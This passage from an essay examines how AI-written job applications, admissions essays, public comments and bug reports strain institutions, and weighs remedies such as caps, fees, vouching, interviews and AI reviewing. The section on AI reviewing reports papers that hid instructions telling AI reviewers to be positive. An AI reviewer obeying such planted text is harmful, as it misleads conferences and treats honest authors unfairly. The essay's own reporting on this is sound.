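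In a 2023 experiment, 343 job candidates and entrepreneurs each wrote pitches for a field they had worked in and for one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Experienced evaluators then estimated how likely each writer was to have the relevant background. Access to ChatGPT raised the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. But it reduced errors for writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them considerably more than the non-experts.

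The evaluators judged the authors poorly even without AI. For pitches written without ChatGPT, the published counts imply an average squared error of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting every author at 50%. Paid participants judging strangers may take less care than a manager filling a real post, but the result is a reason to be cautious about regretting the loss of a signal that experienced readers used so poorly.

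The clarity view therefore seems right for capable people held back by language, and the signalling view for fluent writers competing to seem keen. This could change, because all these experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier. Better models need less guidance from the writer, which would probably shrink the experts' advantage.

### More applications for each job

When letters take little effort to write and each one counts for less, applicants have good reason to send more. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after. Employers appear to have considered about 17 of them, up from 12, which is more applications but a smaller share. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in applications when the writing button appeared, perhaps because the site limits how many each worker can send in a month.

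British graduate employers received an average of 141 applications per job in 2026, up from 86 in 2023, according to Institute of Student Employers figures cited in *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026). The average was already 140 in 2025. Tyler (2026), in *The application explosion*, names AI as one of four causes, along with a tighter job market, candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, and lower academic requirements.

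Tyler reports that applications per vacancy rose by 14% in 2025 while graduate opportunities fell by 8%. The fall in opportunities alone would have raised the ratio by about 9%, even if people had sent the same number of applications as the year before. But 38% of employers received more applications while hiring the same number of graduates or fewer, so a shortage of jobs can't explain the whole increase. By October 2026, ISE (2026) was reporting that the number of graduate jobs had stabilised but that record applications and misconduct with AI were disrupting recruitment.

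Some readers already use other evidence. In *AI killed the cover letter* (Gioino, 2026), the Wharton economist Judd Kessler says the best letters he has received in 15 years of hiring research assistants all came in the past 12 months. They discuss his research so knowledgeably that he no longer takes such knowledge as a sign of interest. He looks instead at who takes his course or comes to his office hours. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first tenth of a job and see how it goes.

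Dropping in on Kessler and taking a trial contract are both costly signals in Spence's sense, and both seem likely to work. But they are far harder for some people than for others, for reasons unrelated to ability. A student at another university cannot drop in, and someone with a full-time job may not be able to take a trial contract.

### Admissions essays

Cui and colleagues warn that colleges may have no substitute for the essay comparable to the client reviews that Freelancer.com could rely on. Colleges can still judge ability from school grades and, in many cases, test scores, but the essay is harder to replace as a source on what applicants care about and have lived through.

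Lee, Alvero and colleagues, in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective American university with essays that language models wrote in answer to the same questions. The AI essays were recognisably different from the applicants' essays and more similar to one another. Telling the model an applicant's sex, race and home area did little to make its writing resemble that of real applicants from the same group. An applicant who pastes in the question and submits the result will therefore probably have an essay much like those of others who did the same, which is a disadvantage at a college that rejects most applicants.

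If an applicant supplies real memories and lets AI arrange them, the essay may still convey who the person is, but no longer how well they write. Duke University drew roughly this distinction in 2024, when it stopped giving essays a numerical score but continued to read them for what they revealed about the applicant. Virginia Tech, by contrast, had AI score essays alongside a human reader in 2025. This saves staff time but can't recover information the essays no longer contain.

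Application essays were an uneven test of effort long before ChatGPT, because wealthy families could pay consultants to help with them. AI may partly have extended that help to everyone.

### Letters as a measure of public opinion

Officials read letters from the public to find out what people want and how strongly they feel. How much AI affects what they learn depends on whether they count the letters.

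American federal agencies generally have to invite comments before adopting a regulation. They must consider the comments and respond to the significant points, but the process is not a vote. A single comment with new evidence should outweigh a million copies of a slogan. In principle, then, a flood of AI comments gives agencies more to read but doesn't change what they decide.

People have long tried to influence decisions through sheer numbers of submissions. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for some 8.5 million of these, and one college student for another 7.7 million. None of this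 needed a language model, but repeated wording exposed many of the fakes, and a language model can phrase every comment differently.

In 2025, southern California's regional air quality agency considered rules to move homes away from gas heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026. When staff contacted a few of the supposed commenters, some said they had not written anything. The board narrowly rejected the rules. The comments may not have changed any votes, but most board members are local politicians, who have more reason than agency staff to care how many people seem angry.

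Legislators are even more exposed to AI-written mail, because they read their mail partly to learn how many voters care about an issue. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could spot it. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,100 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. GPT-3 wrote far worse than current models, so legislative staff today are even less likely to be able to tell from the prose whether AI wrote an email.

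A constituent who has AI draft a letter may mean every word, and people who struggle to write have as much right to be heard as anyone else. But the office loses a sense of how strongly they feel. If a constituent spent an evening on a letter about a bus route, they probably cared enough to remember the issue at the next election. They may have forgotten it by the weekend if they only clicked a button in an advocacy app.

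## Can filters, fees and new rules restore the balance?

An institution that gets too many submissions can have AI read them, cap or charge for them, check who sent them, or ask for something other than text. Software projects offer good examples of these remedies because the surge in submissions reached them early and their maintainers write about it openly.

### How curl dealt with false reports

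curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it with a small team. In 2019 the project set up a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. By mid-2025, about a fifth of the reports were AI-written nonsense, describing functions that didn't exist or crashes that had never happened. Only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

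Stenberg tried milder remedies first, according to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but not enough. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive them.

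When curl went back to HackerOne in March, the false reports had almost disappeared. The share that described real vulnerabilities rose to about 15%, roughly its level before AI. Asked what he had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which supports his explanation. Ending the bounty may also have driven away some people who only wanted the money. But if Stenberg is mostly right, better AI solved the problem of false reports after his own filters had failed.

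The number of reports to curl kept growing, from about two a week in mid-2025 to about ten a day during one stretch of October 2026, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, with better reports taking longer. He also quotes a security company's example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reading them would cost $128,000, or about $400 for every dollar spent on the scan.

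Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the frequent advice to ignore anything AI produced, because the reports are now usually accurate and leaving a real flaw unfixed would put curl's users at risk. The project has no legal duty to respond, but if it refuses to list a real flaw in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, the person who found it can appeal and have someone else list it.

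Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He accepted that risk because the main maintainers were close to their limit. The project also now lets each contributor have at most two code changes awaiting review.

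The early results are fairly good. Only eight reports arrived in the third week of November, none of them a real vulnerability, and the public list was attracting new helpers, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (November 21, 2026). More than 200 people had contributed code during 2026, a record, and many of the newcomers were using AI. AI is therefore adding to curl's capacity as well as its workload, although Stenberg now spends more time checking newcomers' contributions. *Daniel's week* (December 5, 2026) reports that he had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with the next release and had postponed 25 new findings until after that release.

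### When the reports are right

The 25 findings came from OSS Scanner, a free service in which the AI company Anthropic searches software for flaws if the maintainers ask. An earlier batch of 45 had arrived in a single email on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five of these were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Over 90% of the findings identified something worth fixing, so a filter for false reports would have let nearly all of them through. Eleven remained unfixed after two weeks, and Stenberg was wondering whether such trivial findings justified staying in the scheme.

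Much the same is happening across the industry. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and the security company VulnCheck believes they found most of them with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026).

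| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers are fixing a larger share of reports than in May, but the number of unfixed reports has tripled. Some of those were only weeks old in November, and some will turn out to be false alarms, so the final share fixed should be higher than 12%.

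A lower figure has circulated more widely. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of only 217 flaws marked as fixed, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have been repaired.

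Even so, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reasonably argues in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else, possibly an attacker, is to find the same flaw. Between September and November, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. But so far VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic.

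Anthropic has its own backlog of possible software flaws to check. By October its models had produced over 29,000 and its staff had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which describes human checking as the bottleneck. The service, OSS Scanner, avoids this bottleneck by letting maintainers do the checking, but that moves the backlog to people with less money to deal with it.

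Sorting by importance helps more than filtering out errors. The curl project treated 36 of the 45 findings as ordinary bugs, so it didn't have to write a formal security advisory for each, and volunteers could fix them when they had time. A benefits office can't do this with valid claims, because each claimant is entitled to a decision.

### Caps, fees and vouching

Publishers faced this problem before most institutions did. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that considers stories from anyone, closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and 700 genuine ones in under three weeks. Its editor, Neil Clarke, refused to charge a fee because it would also exclude honest writers, especially in poorer countries. The magazine reopened the next month without a fee and began screening for suspicious stories.

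In September 2023, Amazon limited authors who self-publish on its site to three new titles a day. One account could still publish more than 1,000 books a year, so the cap affects only people who produce books in bulk. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, set a tighter limit of six grant applications a year for each lead researcher, after seeing some submit more than 40 in a single round.

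Caps work well when a few people send a large share of the submissions, but they do little when everybody sends one or two more. The second case may be closer to what is happening at machine-learning conferences, where researchers in the field publish much of their work. ICLR, one of the largest, received about 11,600 papers for its 2025 meeting and about 19,500 for 2026. Some of that growth is due to the field's rapid expansion. Pangram, the company whose detector Shah and Levy used on court complaints, judged only 1% of the 2026 papers to be entirely AI-written. But that figure leaves out researchers who use AI for part of the work, which can also help them finish more papers.

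Another conference, IJCAI, introduced a fee for 2026 that partly avoids Clarke's objection. It charged $100 for each paper if any of its authors had another submission in the same round. A student with one paper could submit it for free, while a laboratory sending 20 had to consider whether the weakest five were worth $500. The fee only works if the conference knows who the authors are, but academics want credit under their own names, so they have little reason to conceal their identities with new accounts as curl's reporters did.

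Institutions can also rely on a person's record or on somebody who will vouch for them. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules twice. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for first-time authors, who now generally need an established author to endorse them. An endorsement is hard to fake and takes an expert a few minutes, but it is hardest to get for capable people who know nobody in the field.

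A lottery would reduce the advantage of a polished application. Piper (2025), in *AI broke job hunting. I think I have a fix*, recalls a proposal by the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall to screen grant applications for basic competence and draw the winners at random. They argued that reviewers could barely predict which of the better projects would succeed, so a draw would lose little information and save a lot of writing. However, once AI does the writing, a lottery gives people a reason to enter as often as they can, so it would also need a cap on entries.

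### Can AI do the reading?

Many reviewers already use AI for some of their work. Pangram, an AI-detection company, judged 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews written for ICLR's 2026 meeting to be entirely AI-generated. Authors who spent months on a paper may therefore have it judged by a reviewer who barely looked at it, and the conference can't easily tell which reviews reflect an expert's opinion.

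Two conferences have tested AI reviewing openly. For ICLR's 2025 meeting, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, had AI comment on more than 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews, pointing out vague, mistaken or rude remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large conference, added a clearly labelled AI review to each of almost 23,000 papers. The AI produced them all in under a day, but gave no scores and made no decisions. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews more technically accurate than the human ones.

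These results are encouraging for a field short of reviewers, but neither test measured whether AI helps a conference accept better papers, which matters more than whether people like the reviews. Authors can also game AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. A conference can search for hidden text, but it will have more trouble with authors who keep revising a draft until an AI reviewer gives it a higher score.

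### Interviews in place of letters

The best evidence that AI can replace a lost signal comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

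Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer from recruiters than those interviewed by a person (9.7% against 8.7%). They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. Since these last two increases were almost equal, the additional recruits were about as likely as the others to stay that long. The AI interviews also drew out more information relevant to the job, and 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

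This is a large randomised experiment in a real company, and it measured what employers care about. But it compared AI interviews with human ones, not with letters, so the case for replacing letters depends on cost. Staff can't interview all 141 applicants for a post, the recent average for British graduate jobs, but an AI agent can. A spoken interview also especially suits customer service, because talking to strangers is most of the job. For other jobs, applicants might read out answers that another AI supplies, and employers may need supervised or face-to-face tests.

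The interviews also restore some of the effort of applying, since an applicant has to attend each one. If each takes 20 minutes, 141 applicants together spend 47 hours on one vacancy, and 140 of them don't get the job. Employers' time used to limit how many people they interviewed, but an employer that pays almost nothing for an interview has little reason to limit the number.

### What governments have done

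Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded explicitly in 56% of their 84 cases of possible flooding, though often only by publishing guidance on using AI.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 21 (25%) | Software to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil |
| New friction | 14 (17%) | Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
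| Redesign | 13 (15%) | A South Korean service for checking that case numbers are real |

The AI tools nearly always handled a single step of a process, and the redesigns were all small. Schmitz and colleagues still doubt that a flood of submissions will severely disrupt government. Officials overcame earlier surges with fees, identity checks and per-person limits, and can do so again.

That judgement rests mostly on precedent, and AI weakens some of the old barriers. The puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots no longer work reliably. Many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications. But where fees are legal, better software doesn't reduce them, and a chatbot can't attend an appointment in person. Governments can probably keep their offices from being overwhelmed if they are willing to turn people away.

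Schmitz and colleagues worry that once a surge in submissions has begun, a government may have only harmful options left. Fees and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. Better forms, shared records and digital identity would spare those people, but they can take years and often need new laws. Schmitz and colleagues recommend finding the services exposed to a surge now and connecting them to digital identity systems, so that offices can limit submissions per person without charging anyone.

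In *When AI floods government services* (2026), the Dutch research institute TNO, which worked with Schmitz, suggests eliminating applications for certain benefits by paying them automatically to everyone who qualifies. That would end the flood of applications but probably cost more, because budgets often assume that many eligible people will never apply. It can't work for complaints or lawsuits, since no official record shows who has a grievance.

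### Whom friction keeps out

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) showed that a pointless burden, which they called an ordeal, can direct help to those who need it. Suppose a government gives $60 of groceries to anyone who queues for two hours. Someone who could earn $50 an hour would lose $100 by queuing, so they stay away. Someone who could earn $10 an hour would lose $20 and come out $40 ahead. The queue wastes time, but it screens out higher earners without anyone having to check incomes.

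The argument fails when the burden is heavier for the people the programme is meant to help. This is often true of forms and legal letters, which are hardest for people who read poorly or are ill. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices where people could get help applying for disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The largest falls were among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings, so the extra difficulty made the programme worse at reaching the people it was meant for.

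Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have deterred people more than the longer journey did. This matters for institutions tempted to do nothing about a flood of applications, because a long queue is also an ordeal, and AI doesn't shorten the wait for someone who needs the money this month.

Mowshowitz would rather charge money than waste people's time, and refunding the fee to winners can keep it from excluding as many good claims. In the filing example, each claimant spends $2 on an AI-written claim. If the office also charges a $20 fee and refunds it to anyone who wins, the claimant with a 5% chance of $300 expects to recover $15 but pays $21 on average, because they lose the fee 19 times out of 20. They have no reason to file. The claimant with an 80% chance of $45 expects to recover $36 and pays $6 on average, so filing is worthwhile. It is also worthwhile for someone with a 95%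 chance of recovering $20, who expects $19 and pays $3 on average but would have been shut out by an ordinary $20 fee.

Claimants would still need $20 up front, so the office would have to waive the fee for some, as federal judges can. Fining people whose claims fail, an option Schmitz and colleagues list, would avoid that problem but deter cautious people with good claims. Either way, the office would have to make sound decisions. A public body that keeps the money whenever it refuses a request has an incentive to refuse more, and information regulators already overturn many refusals.
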